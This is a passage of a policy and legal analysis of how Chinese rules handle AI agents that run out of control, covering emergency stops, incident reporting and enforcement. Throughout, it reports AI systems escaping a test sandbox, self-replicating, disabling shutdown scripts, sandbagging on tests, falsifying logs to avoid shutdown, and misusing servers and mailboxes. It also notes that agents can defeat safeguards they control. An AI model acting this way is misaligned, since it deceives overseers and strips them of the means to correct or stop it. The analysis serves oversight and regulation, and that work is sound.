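The company's liability doesn't depend on the label. If the database contained customers' personal information, Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies, because it covers loss as well as leaks. The company must take remedial measures at once and notify the authorities. It must also notify the people affected, unless its measures have effectively prevented harm to them. As with the price list, there is no crime without intent. However, according to Mondaq, a company that failed to set sensible permissions or an approval step may also face penalties under data law and claims for breach of contract or damages.

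The mandatory standard on agents could change this. If its drafters define loss of control over permissions and prescribe a test for it, a provider whose product fails the test would break the law even if no database had been lost.

### Kimi K3

In August 2026, Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. The operational definition fits this incident poorly because the model was being evaluated, not working for a customer. Version 3.0 fits it better because leaving an isolated environment is one of the behaviours listed in the box. The incident is only a small piece of evidence about loss of human control, since escaping one sandbox is much less than keeping hold of resources while people try to take them back.

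The incident probably has no consequences for Moonshot under Chinese law. It took place abroad, and no Chinese rule expressly requires a developer to test whether a model can escape or to report what foreign testers find. If the same thing happened on a Chinese company's server and the model intruded on someone else's network, the company would be responsible under Article 29 of the Cybersecurity Law. With an open-weight model, the responsible party would presumably be whoever was running the copy, who might not be the developer.

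Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, proposes direct channels for Chinese and American companies and researchers to share safety information. Such a channel would be useful after an escape like this one, because the testers know how the model got out and the developer can best retrain it.

### A model that copies itself

Self-replication has been part of the extreme scenario since 2024, but copying alone doesn't show that anyone has lost control. Cloud software routinely starts extra copies of an agent when there is more work and removes them later. If a company's agent copies itself to another of the company's servers without permission, that is operational loss of control. It would start to be realistic to call it loss of human control only if copies reached machines the company doesn't run and kept reappearing after people deleted them.

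In 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University reported that a model from Meta copied itself in 50 per cent of trials and one from Alibaba in 90 per cent (*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). The researchers had given the models suitable tools and the goal of replicating, so the results don't show whether the models would try to replicate without being told to. Other Chinese researchers have since tried to quantify the risk that agents replicate, according to AI Safety in China.

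The legal consequences depend largely on where the copy goes. An unauthorized copy on another company's server is an intrusion, with the same consequences as in the case of the price list. A copy on the company's own server normally breaks no law, even if nobody asked for it and the agent concealed it. Safety researchers would take it very seriously, but the company doesn't have to tell anyone.

The closest binding requirement is the ethics review, which covers the developer's plans for monitoring a system.

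### How likely and how urgent

Chinese experts disagree about how much attention the extreme scenario deserves. One safety report acknowledges that people could lose control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the report comes from CAICT, the state-affiliated think tank that tested the coding models, and gives this risk medium-to-low priority for governance because it is unlikely in the near term.

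The ranking makes sense for a regulator with limited staff, because fraud, data leaks and malware already have victims and work on them brings measurable results. But near-term likelihood is a poor guide to priorities when safeguards take years to develop and the harm may be irreversible. The ranking also appears to date from late 2025, before most of the incidents that prompted Wang Lihong's warning. At around the same time, an expert at a leading national security think tank was more worried. AI Safety in China reports that this expert warned of humans losing control over AI and of great powers misjudging each other because of the technology.

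The experts cited in Geopolitechs' article on the Opinions think hard limits, such as spending ceilings and access permissions, are enough. Their view is close to that of Chinese policymakers, who, according to CNA, generally treat AI as powerful but governable, with risks that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain.

Whether they are right depends largely on who can change the limits. If a bank enforces a spending ceiling on its own computers, which the agent can't access, the ceiling holds whatever the agent tries. A shutdown script is much weaker if it runs on a machine the agent administers, as the cases in version 3.0 illustrate.

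HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) mentions agents that changed system permissions in the middle of the night, secretly used a company's servers to mine cryptocurrency, or emptied a safety manager's private mailbox. The article doesn't name the companies or describe how the agents were set up, so it is hard to judge how much stricter permissions would have helped. They would very likely have protected the mailbox, because the agent couldn't have emptied it without the right to delete email. They might not have stopped the agent that changed system permissions, if it could already grant permissions to itself.

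The argument for quotas and permissions is therefore convincing for an office agent with a narrow job, but less so for a frontier model that is good at finding security flaws, because nobody can be sure the sandbox has no gaps for it to find.

Several researchers want to set limits before models reach dangerous abilities. At the Shanghai conference, Hu Xia of Shanghai AI Lab said that attacks involving AI had already occurred and that developers needed policies and tools for safe development soon. Concordia AI presented a monitoring report on 47 frontier models from around the world, saying that models could find software vulnerabilities on their own and that AI was beginning to improve itself recursively, which could produce unforeseeable behaviour. It also said that AI was shortening some research cycles from years to days, which left people less time to review the results. If that is true,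 a government that waits for a problem before writing limits may be several generations of models too late.

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI had already proposed such limits in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* of July 2025. The framework sets red lines for risks that nobody should accept and yellow lines as early warnings. A model that has crossed neither is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with continued monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment. In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both. The risks include self-replication, strategic deception and AI research that runs out of control, as well as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

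In an accompanying technical report, the researchers tested the models of the time and found that none had crossed a red line. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models had reached the yellow zone. No model had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. The cyberattack result is almost certainly out of date, because Concordia AI reported a year later on models that find vulnerabilities by themselves.

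People can accept thresholds of this kind without agreeing on how likely the extreme scenario is. CAICT could continue to consider it remote and still agree that a developer should stop if its model crosses a red line. Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". Thresholds would make that difference less important.

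As version 3.0 makes clear, however, these thresholds work only if tests reliably show when a model has reached them, and some models deliberately perform worse when they recognize a test. A result in the green zone could then mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it hid it. The framework is also voluntary, and China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count that Thorbecke cites. Most of their developers have never promised to observe a red line.

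TC260's risk grading comes closest to official thresholds. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 has five levels, which depend on where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Sector regulators can then turn the levels into detailed rules. This approach suits a hospital's diagnostic agent better than a new model still in the laboratory. The new model has few users and no fixed application, so two of the three criteria would lower its risk grade even if it were the most capable model in the country.

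## Emergency stopping

Version 3.0 of the Safety Framework describes models that disabled a shutdown script and kept working, so a developer can't assume that a stop mechanism will work just because it exists. The various Chinese terms for halting AI cover five different acts: a user cancelling a task, a person taking over from the system, an automatic circuit breaker cutting it off, a provider suspending the service, and a regulator ordering a suspension or recall.

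No binding Chinese rule requires all five for agents, and none prescribes a general stop button like the one in the European Union's AI Act for high-risk systems. The Companion Measures have the strictest wording.

| Kind of stop | Closest Chinese text | Force | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user cancels | Companion Measures, Article 19 | Binding | Covers companion chatbots only |
| A person takes over | Companion Measures, Article 13 | Binding, but softer than the draft | The provider can intervene without a human operator |
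| A circuit breaker trips | Convention of November 2026; Articles 2 and 10 of the Opinions | Industry pledge; policy document | No trigger or threshold |
| A provider suspends the service | Companion Measures, Article 24; generative AI measures, Article 14 | Binding | The first covers companions; the second covers illegal content and illegal use |
| A regulator orders suspension or recall | Companion Measures, Article 30; Article 11 of the Opinions | Binding; policy document | Suspension is a penalty and may come late; recall needs a basis in other law |

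### What a stop has to do

An agent works in a loop. The language model generates an instruction, such as to send an email. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model generates the next one. The simplest stop ends this loop, but it does not reverse a payment the bank has already accepted or end a program the agent has started on another machine. A complete stop also has to revoke the agent's passwords and keys, cancel its pending jobs and, where possible, undo what it has done.

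Article 2 of the Opinions comes closest to covering this sequence. In the Chinese text on Sinocism, the three agencies call for better capabilities to discover, intervene in, block and recover from (发现、干预、阻断、恢复) agents' non-compliant behaviour. If the trading company's office agent tries to email the customer list to an outsider, the company could discover this from the unfamiliar address, intervene by pausing the agent, and block the message. Little can be recovered once the email has gone, whereas deleted files can be restored if someone kept a backup.

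The sentence describes the kind of tools officials should support and does not place a duty on developers. It appears in an item about software tools, in the chapter on technical foundations, and its main verb is "enhance" (提升). Article 10, in the security chapter, also states an aim, which Geopolitechs translates as stronger "interception and blocking capabilities". Neither article specifies how quickly a stop must work or who may trigger it.

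### A user cancels

Under Article 19 of the final Companion Measures, a provider must offer an easy way to exit the service. When a user asks to leave, through on-screen controls or by speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep the user from leaving. The draft of December 2025 already required a prompt stop but did not mention voice commands or prolonging the conversation. The ban on prolonging the conversation makes sense for a chatbot that plays a devoted partner, since it might otherwise respond to a goodbye by pleading with the user to stay.

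The Measures don't cover work assistants, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) confirms. Users in China therefore have an enforceable right to end a chat with an AI companion, but no equally explicit right to stop an agent paying invoices. Article 6 of the Opinions gives users the final decision over what an agent does, which ought to include cancelling, but the Opinions carry no penalties. In the November convention, the companies promise users final control over "important matters", but it is unclear whether a routine task counts.

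MIIT has proposed a similar switch for humanoid robots. In December 2026 the ministry said it would seek comment on a proposal to develop a mandatory national ethics standard, Global Times (2026) reported. The standard would let users turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch and require their confirmation before any intimate physical contact. It still has to go through drafting, consultation and approval, and until then no manufacturer has to fit the switch. Chinese companies made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, so many machines will probably be in use before the standard applies.

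The switch would not be an emergency stop in the engineering sense either. An emergency stop on a factory robot halts its motion, but a humanoid robot with its emotional mode off could still walk into someone. Global Times mentions no button for halting the humanoid robot's movements.

### A person takes over

The draft Companion Measures required the provider to have a human take over the conversation (由人工接管对话) and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact if the user explicitly talked of carrying out suicide or self-harm. Article 13 of the final version still requires the provider to contact them, but replaces the human takeover with a duty to intervene with "necessary measures", such as offering appropriate help. Concordia AI, in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, counts the takeover among the requirements that would have been difficult for industry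 to implement at scale.

The difficulty depends on the size of the service. If one user in a thousand reaches such a crisis each year, a service with a million users would have about three cases a day, and one with 100 million would have nearly 300. A small team could handle three, but it would need trained people on call at all hours, and false alarms might far outnumber the real cases. The cost argument is fairly convincing for a start-up and less so for a company the size of ByteDance.

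A drawback of the softer wording is that the model stays in the conversation even though its earlier replies may have made the crisis worse. A provider that displays a hotline number and texts the emergency contact could argue that it has complied. A regulator could reply that a human was "necessary" in that case, but the provider would find out only afterwards. The draft also included human takeovers in the provider's safety assessment, whereas the final text refers to "intervention management".

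The final duty is broader in other respects. A provider must also intervene and call the contact when a user is suffering, or has suffered, a major loss of property. The draft required a call over threats to property only for elderly users. It also made contact details compulsory only for minors and the elderly, whereas under Article 12 of the final version providers are to ask users in general for information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact.

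Taking over from an agent is harder than taking over a chat. An operator who joins a chat can read the recent messages, but one who interrupts an agent halfway through moving a company's accounts has to work out which records it has already changed. The trial ethics Measures require reviewers to consider whether users can intervene in a system's basic operations, but they don't require reviewers to consider whether a person could complete a task the agent had started.

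The advisory texts go a little further. Besides emergency controls, the first version of the Safety Framework recommended that users in key sectors be able to switch quickly to manual or traditional systems after an accident. This is sensible because stopping a system can itself do harm. For example, a hospital that switches off the agent managing its drug orders needs nurses who still know how to place those orders. The "system intervention mechanisms" in TC260's study of agent threats are also only advice.

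### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker doesn't need someone watching and might, for example, halt an agent that sends a hundred emails in a minute. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the "abnormal circuit-breaking" (异常熔断) in the November convention is one of several mechanisms against agents that overstep their authority, leak private data or run out of control because of technical defects or external attacks. Those causes may not cover an agent that breaks a rule because this is the quickest way to finish its task, since it has not been attacked and its developer may dispute that it is defective.

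The main difficulty is choosing the limit at which the circuit breaker stops the agent. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the breaker wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will stop the agent ten times a day. Staff will soon ask for a looser setting, which lets more real faults through. A spending limit avoids much of this trouble because spending is easy to measure, but "abnormal" behaviour is not, and the Opinions don't define it.

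Like a spending limit, a circuit breaker works only if the agent can't change it. An agent can also defeat a breaker that relies on a log the agent writes, so it is safer for the breaker to monitor what leaves the system, such as payments and network connections.

### Agents that expect a shutdown

Chinese experiments show why the log matters. In dilemma tests by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, published as *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, agents falsified logs and hid errors when they saw signs of a coming shutdown. According to Concordia AI's summary, the researchers identified this self-preservation as one of two main triggers of misbehaviour, along with loyalty, in which an agent bent the rules for the party it served at the expense of broader safety.

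The misbehaviour rate of more than 65 per cent in most of the models covers all kinds of misbehaviour, so it does not measure how often agents resist shutdown. Falsifying a log is different from disabling a stop switch, but the effect may be much the same in practice, because people have no reason to use the switch if the agent hides its errors.

Better reasoning shifted the models from strategic deception towards breaking rules openly and justifying it, but did not make them behave better. That shift would help a circuit breaker, since open violations are easier to detect. However, the Fudan University experiments suggested nearly the opposite, because the stronger agents were the ones that concealed what they did.

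The Fudan researchers used AutoControl Arena, an automated framework. Files, databases and tool outputs in its test environments run as real code, while a language model writes the dialogue and other changing content. Both findings may be correct, because the two teams used different scenarios and better reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model stronger in every respect. A company choosing a breaker should prepare for concealment, because it is the harder case.

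Researchers at Tianjin University studied what to do after an agent has gone wrong. Their framework, AIR (Agent Incident Response), works within the agent's loop. It detects an incident while the agent is running, guides the agent through containing the damage and recovering with the tools it already has, and then writes a new rule to block similar failures. These steps closely resemble the four verbs in Article 2 of the Opinions. In tests on coding agents, computer-use agents and embodied agents, AIR succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time at detection, remediation and preventing a repeat.

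These rates are high for a research system, but all three steps have to succeed. If each succeeded exactly 90 per cent of the time and the failures were independent, all three would succeed in about 73 per cent of incidents. AIR also relies on the faulty agent to repair the damage. That is reasonable when the agent has deleted the wrong folder, but risky when someone has hijacked it or it hides its errors to avoid a shutdown. In those cases it is better to cut the agent off first and let another system clean up.

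### Providers and regulators

Under Article 24 of the Companion Measures, a provider that finds a major safety risk in its service must act, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service, and keep records. The draft instead covered users who posed or faced a major risk (the Chinese wording allows both readings), and required the provider to restrict or end the service to them and report to the authorities. The final text is more useful as an emergency stop because it covers a fault in the system itself, but it omits the reporting duty.

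Providers of generative AI services offered to the public must immediately suspend the generation of illegal content and correct the model, for instance by retraining it, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The rule covers illegal content, so it may not expressly require a provider to suspend an agent that deletes a customer's files.

If a companion provider doesn't act, the authorities can summon its legal representative or another senior manager and demand changes. They can also require it to stop registering new users. If the provider refuses to correct a violation, or the circumstances are serious, they can order it to stop the service, unless another statute or regulation sets the penalty. Article 25 also requires app stores to refuse, suspend or remove companion apps that break state rules. Removal prevents new downloads but doesn't delete the app from phones that already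 have it.

An order to stop a service is a penalty, so a company facing one can normally demand a hearing under the Administrative Penalty Law. The order may therefore come long after an agent has caused damage. In urgent cases, officials would probably have to rely on the provider's cooperation, which large Chinese companies rarely refuse.

Recall is even less settled, because Article 11 of the Opinions leaves recall powers to other laws. The Consumer Protection Law lets authorities order a business to recall defective goods or stop a defective service if it endangers people or property. That could cover a household's shopping agent, but not an agent that a company buys for its office, because the company is not a consumer. It is also unclear what recalling software means. Recall might mean a forced update for a hosted agent, and little more than a request to delete a downloaded one.

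### Emergency plans and reporting deadlines

TC260 issued its practice guide on emergency response for generative AI services on 22 September 2025. According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), the guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, and grades their severity by criteria such as the importance of the affected services and data and the size of business losses. The public had less than two weeks to comment on the draft, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security* (2024).

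The guide divides the work into preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and review. According to Digital Policy Alert, it also recommends an incident response team, regular training and emergency drills. Drills are probably the most useful part for stopping an agent, because they show whether the employee on night duty can find the switch and has permission to use it. The guide is advisory, but the Cybersecurity Law separately requires network operators to prepare emergency plans and start them immediately when an incident occurs.

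The Measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents are binding and have applied since 1 November 2025. They cover owners and managers of networks as well as companies that provide network services, so an ordinary firm with an office agent can fall under them. The deadlines in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* run from the moment an organization learns of an incident that reaches the reporting grade:

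| Organization or system affected | First report | Deadline | Onward report to national authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | Responsible security authority and police | 1 hour | Within half an hour, for the more serious incidents |
| Central government bodies and affiliated institutions | Their own cyberspace affairs office | 2 hours | Within 1 hour, for the more serious incidents |
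| Other network operators | Provincial cyberspace authority | 4 hours | Within 1 hour |

The national regulator might therefore hear of a serious incident at an ordinary company five hours after the company discovered it. If the cause or likely effects are still unclear at the deadline, the company may send basic information first and the rest within 24 hours. It must send a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. Suspected crimes must be reported to the police immediately.

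None of these deadlines requires an organization to stop anything. The first report must describe what the organization has done and whether it worked, so a company that left the agent running would have to say so. Organizations also have an incentive to act early, because those that took appropriate steps to limit the damage and reported properly may receive a lighter penalty or none. Penalties are heavier if late, incomplete or false reports lead to significant harm.

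The definition of an incident leaves out near misses. An event counts only if it harms a network, an information system or data and has an adverse effect on the country, society or the economy. If an agent disables its shutdown script during a test and engineers cut the power in time, the company probably has nothing to report, even though other developers would benefit from knowing about it. Falsified logs can also delay reporting, because the time limit runs from when the organization learns of the incident.

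Stopping an agent quickly can also destroy evidence, because some information about what it was doing may exist only in working memory and disappear when the program ends. The incident report must cover what China Law Library translates as "environmental protection at the incident site", which presumably means preserving the scene. A good emergency plan first cuts off the agent's network access and credentials, then saves a copy of its state before shutting it down.

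### Where the agent runs

If the trading company's agent starts sending customer data to outsiders, how quickly anyone can stop it depends largely on whose computers it runs on.

A hosted agent is the easiest to stop because the provider runs the loop on its own servers. The provider can end one customer's session, or switch off a function for everyone, as ByteDance and Alibaba announced they would do in July. It can also delete any mailbox keys it has stored. But how fast it must react is mainly a matter of contract, because an office agent isn't a companion service and Article 24 of the Companion Measures therefore doesn't apply. A small customer may be unable to reach anyone at night. If the provider instead stops the agent for all customers, it may interrupt thousands of tasks that were going well.

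No provider can switch off a locally installed agent such as OpenClaw. The owner can turn off the machine, but many owners give instructions through a chat app and may be in another city when something goes wrong. If the agent ignores a message telling it to stop, the owner needs another way to stop it. Some programs also restart automatically with the computer. The safest course is to revoke the agent's keys from another device, which works even if the agent keeps running. The list of keys that the AIIA guide recommends for removing an agent would also be useful in an emergency. If the agent uses a model on a company's servers, the company can also refuse the agent's requests, but it has to know which account is causing the trouble. This option isn't available if the agent runs its own local model.

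The developer of an open-weight model can't stop the copies that others already have. A regulator can act against a Chinese company that offers a copy to the public, and a cloud company can shut down a server it rents out, but each such stop affects only one copy or group of copies. If the model itself has a fault, such as a tendency to ignore instructions in long tasks, someone would have to find and warn every operator. No Chinese rule requires developers to keep a list of operators, and such a list would be incomplete anyway because the model can be downloaded freely. Safeguards before release therefore matter more for these models than any stop afterwards.

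Stopping is also difficult when agents from several firms work together. Suppose the trading company's agent orders goods from a supplier's agent, which books a lorry through a carrier's agent. When the trading company stops its own agent, the other two carry on because they still treat the order as valid. The technical standards on agent interconnection offer a partial solution by providing for an agent's identity to be suspended or withdrawn. Other agents could then refuse its messages, provided they check its status before each step. But withdrawing an identity doesn't cancel an earlier order. To cancel it, the agents need a common cancellation message and an agreement on who pays for the lorry.

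The November convention promises a clear division of responsibility, which could become the basis for such agreements. The incident-reporting Measures help less, because the contracts they require only oblige an organization's cybersecurity and maintenance suppliers to notify it of incidents. The carrier is neither kind of supplier, so it may not learn of the fault until its lorry arrives and there is nothing to collect.

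## How the rules are enforced

A company that offers an AI service to the Chinese public usually deals with the regulator around the time of launch, when it assesses its service, files documents with the CAC and answers questions about them. Penalties come later, and many are small for a large company. The sanctions reported for 2025 and 2026 mostly concern labels, missing filings, privacy and misleading advertising. None was for an agent that exceeded its authorization, wrote malicious code or failed to stop.

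### Security assessment and filing

The general rules require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力). They set no minimum number of users. The law firm Han Kun (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, lists five types of algorithm covered by the 2022 provisions: those that generate content, personalize it, rank it, filter search results, or dispatch work and make decisions. For deep synthesis, both the companies that supply the technology and those that run the service must file.

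A chatbot open to everyone easily meets this test. An agent that only pays its owner's invoices is unlikely to sway public opinion, so it may not need a filing of its own, even though it can do more damage than the chatbot.

The Companion Measures are more precise. Under Article 22, in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the Companion Measures (2026), a provider must assess its service and send the report to the provincial CAC office in any of these cases:

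- it launches the service or adds related functions;
- new technology changes the service significantly;
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- there is a risk that could affect national security or the public interest.

The CAC and its provincial offices can also demand an assessment at any other time. The article also requires an assessment at launch, even for a service with no users yet. Legal 500 mentions only major changes after launch and the two user thresholds, which could lead a start-up to think it is exempt.

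The assessment covers training data, users' ages and hours of use, complaints, and how the provider recognizes and helps users in a crisis. It has no item on the tools the system can use or the permissions it has. Leaving these out makes sense for companion chatbots, but the assessment would be a poor model for agents.

Filing is a separate step, and the 2022 algorithm provisions don't require it before launch. A provider has ten working days after starting the service to submit its documents, and the CAC then has 30 working days to register a complete file. In practice the timing is stricter for generative AI, and Legal 500 describes filing as a step providers complete before launch.

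By the CAC's count, 302 generative AI services had completed filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. The total has certainly risen since. Another 105 applications had completed registration (登记), a lighter procedure that local CAC offices handle for products that call an already filed model through an API. Many agents are built this way, so their developers may never go through the full review, and the company that filed the model may know nothing about the tools those developers have added.

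The tests for a filing concentrate on what a model writes, so a model could pass them and still delete a customer's database once someone connects it to a command line. TC260's technical document of February 2024, the forerunner of the recommended standard for generative AI, requires a provider to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors check at least 1,000 answers by hand, and 90 per cent of those must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

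After companion providers file, the CAC checks their filing documents every year, and provincial offices review their assessment reports in writing. If a provider has not carried out its assessment properly, the provincial office orders it to do a new one by a deadline and can inspect its premises.

### Sandboxes and testing

Article 28 of the Companion Measures commits the CAC to guiding the development of a regulatory sandbox for AI safety, a platform where companies test products under official supervision. Xinhua described this as the first time China had set out the idea of an AI sandbox.

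The Measures only encourage providers to connect to the platform. They set no opening date and don't reduce penalties for companies that find a fault there, although doing so would give companies a good reason to test products they are worried about. The article also covers only companion services. A sandbox for agents would need more than a list of questions. It might contain a fake bank account and a mailbox with hidden instructions in some of the messages, and officials might send a stop command in the middle of a task to see whether the agent obeyed.

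MIIT's network-access test for phones with built-in agents has more force, but it covers whether the agent and the device work together, which is narrower than whether the agent behaves well.

### Summonses, orders and small fines

Officials can summon a companion provider's managers (约谈) after an incident, or as soon as they find a fairly serious risk. The summons is not a formal penalty.

Article 30 applies if a provider has broken the Measures and no statute or administrative regulation sets a penalty. Officials start with a warning or public criticism and a deadline for correction. If they then stop the service, they can add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangered people's lives or health and caused harm.

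These amounts are tiny for a company like ByteDance, but the agencies had little room to set them higher. In 2021 the State Council limited new fines in departmental rules to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where a violation threatens life, health or financial security and has caused harm. Higher fines need the State Council's approval.

The 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, available in English from AGORA, set no fines of their own. Where no statute or administrative regulation applies, officials can warn the provider, criticize it publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

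### The Cybersecurity Law

Statutes set the larger fines. The 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law raised the fines in that law. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the new maximum is 10 million yuan for organizations and 1 million yuan for the individuals responsible. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) is an English translation of the amended text. The table shows the lower tiers of fines.

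| Breach | Fine for the organization (yuan) | Fine for individuals responsible (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network operator neglects its security duties | Warning; optional fine of 10,000–50,000 | None |
| The same operator refuses to correct this, or harm to network security results | 50,000–500,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| Operator of critical infrastructure neglects its duties | Warning; optional fine of 50,000–100,000 | None |
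| The same operator refuses to correct this, or harm results | 100,000–1 million | 10,000–100,000 |
| Neglect leads to a mass data leak or partial failure of critical infrastructure | 500,000–2 million | 50,000–200,000 |
| Neglect leads to the loss of critical infrastructure's main functions | 2 million–10 million | 200,000–1 million |
| Intrusion, data theft or supplying tools for them, if not a crime | 100,000–1 million | Up to 1 million, and up to 15 days' detention |

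The two highest levels of fines for neglect cover ordinary operators as well as operators of critical infrastructure, because the Chinese wording refers back to both. A retailer whose agent leaks millions of customer records could therefore be fined up to 2 million yuan. China Daily presents these fines as penalties only for operators of critical infrastructure.

These provisions apply when an agent's failure is also a failure of network security, though none of them mentions agents. Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to take technical measures against viruses and intrusions, monitor their networks, keep the relevant logs for at least six months, and back up and encrypt important data. A company could therefore break the law by letting an agent run without logs, or by giving it access to important data that nobody had backed up.

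If a company's agent breaks into another company's system, as in the case of the competitor's price list, the last row of the table applies, provided the first company was at fault. Anyone the police penalize for such conduct may not hold a key position in network security or operations for five years.

Developers may not put malicious programs in their products, and when they discover a security flaw they must fix it at once and inform users and the authorities. The usual fine is 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if they refuse to correct the violation or if harm results. The legal commentator Fang Yu points out in *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变* that the higher fines for mass data leaks now also apply when malicious programs or security flaws cause the leak. This could affect a developer who knows about a flaw in an agent and doesn't fix it. The law does not mention models that write malicious code at a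 user's request.

The law does not cover many other failures. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, buys goods nobody wanted or continues a harmless task after its owner tells it to stop, it has probably not harmed network security. No fine in the table applies merely because a product has no circuit breaker.

The highest fine for an agent's mistake would probably come under the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover in serious cases. If the trading company's agent sends a list of individual customers to an outsider, the company could therefore face a larger fine under that law than under the Cybersecurity Law.

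Companies that respond well to a violation can often avoid the full penalty. The amended Cybersecurity Law refers to the leniency rules in the Administrative Penalty Law. According to Latham & Watkins, officials may reduce a penalty if the company cooperates or limits the harm, and may waive it for a first violation that caused only minor harm and that the company corrected promptly. A company that cuts off a misbehaving agent within minutes and preserves the evidence has a fair chance of avoiding a fine.

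Article 77 of the amended law also extends liability to overseas organizations and people who endanger China's network security, according to HSF Kramer. Before the change, the law covered only overseas attacks on critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown notes that the police and other authorities can freeze the offender's assets if the consequences are serious. The provision could apply to a foreign company whose AI agent intrudes on a Chinese network, but freezing assets has little effect on a company that has none in China.

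### App stores, suspension and the courts

App stores also help enforce the rules. They remove companion apps that break them, and the Companion Measures require them to check whether each companion app has completed its security assessment and filing. A store can remove an app much faster than an official can impose a fine, and a store that is unsure whether an app complies has good reason not to list it. The Measures don't require this check for other kinds of AI, and an agent that users install from a code repository doesn't pass through an app store.

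An order to suspend or end the service usually costs a provider more than any other administrative sanction. Anyone who intentionally breaks into a system or spreads destructive programs can be prosecuted.

People who suffer losses can also sue. In what Legal 500 calls China's first case on AI hallucinations, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that generative AI is a service, not a product, and that an AI system has no legal personality. A platform is therefore liable only if it was at fault. The court expected providers to take reasonable technical measures to improve accuracy, have a way to correct errors and tell users about the system's limits.

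If other courts extend this reasoning to agents, a company whose agent caused a loss could not rely on the rule that producers are liable for defective products even without fault. It would have to show what the developer did wrong, which would require detailed logs. But the Hangzhou case concerned wrong information. A court might also treat an agent differently if it came preinstalled on a phone, because the buyer purchased a product.

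### Actions taken in 2025 and 2026

The CAC's largest published figures come from a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI. In June 2025 it announced that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including mini-programs, apps and agents, and removed more than 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content. The campaign targeted problems such as unfiled services, face-swapping tools and missing labels, and Chinese platforms also use the word "agent" for custom chatbots that users create. The figures therefore don't show that anyone was punished for something an agent did autonomously.

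A second national campaign followed in April 2026. According to Legal 500, it targeted missing filings, weak content review, problems with training data, missing labels and false or harmful AI-generated information.

In the same month, the CAC directed local authorities to act against three ByteDance apps for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content. Jianying edits video, Maoxiang lets users chat with AI characters, and Jimeng AI generates images and video. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports correction orders and warnings but no fines. The action shows that the CAC is willing to discipline one of the country's largest technology companies, though it chose the mildest sanctions available.

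The other actions had different grounds:

| Date | Target | Ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported January 2026 | App from a Beijing company, with an AI avatar feature | Collecting data and requesting permissions without need | Correction order, warning and fine |
| Late April 2026 | Foreign purchase of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent | Foreign investment security review | Purchase blocked; parties ordered to unwind it |
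| 2026 | Businesses using DeepSeek's name or advertising a "ChatGPT Chinese Version" | Misleading customers | Market regulator found unfair competition |

The Beijing case is the closest to agent behaviour. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (Jin Xin, 2026) reports that the app ran in the background and uploaded records of which other apps the user had installed or deleted, even when the user wasn't using any of its functions. It also asked for storage permissions that the avatar feature didn't need. An agent with too much access could cause the same problem, but here the developer had designed the app to do this. The Manus case, which China Policy describes, concerned who could own the company, not what its agent did.

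ByteDance and Alibaba switched off agent functions in July by their own decision, not under an official sanction. If they did it because of the Companion Measures, the rules changed two major products without a reported penalty.

Some cases probably never become public, since local authorities don't announce every warning. Enforcement also starts with labels for practical reasons. An official can download an app, generate a picture and see within a minute whether it has a label. To show that an agent exceeded its authorization, the official needs the instruction, the permissions and a complete log, and the company holds all three. An operator also has little reason to report an agent that has damaged only the operator's own business.

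In June 2026 the CAC opened a platform where the public can report AI-related violations, and these complaints could change how the rules are enforced. A user whose shopping agent bought the wrong thing can now complain, but officials would still need to find a rule that the provider had broken.

### The Opinions did not take effect on 15 July

The three agencies issued the Opinions on agents on 8 May 2026, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported them the same day. The full text, which Geopolitechs translates, contains neither an effective date nor a penalty clause. One research note written with AI assistance wrongly states that the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026.

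Article 32 of the Companion Measures sets 15 July as the day they take effect, and Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms that they did.

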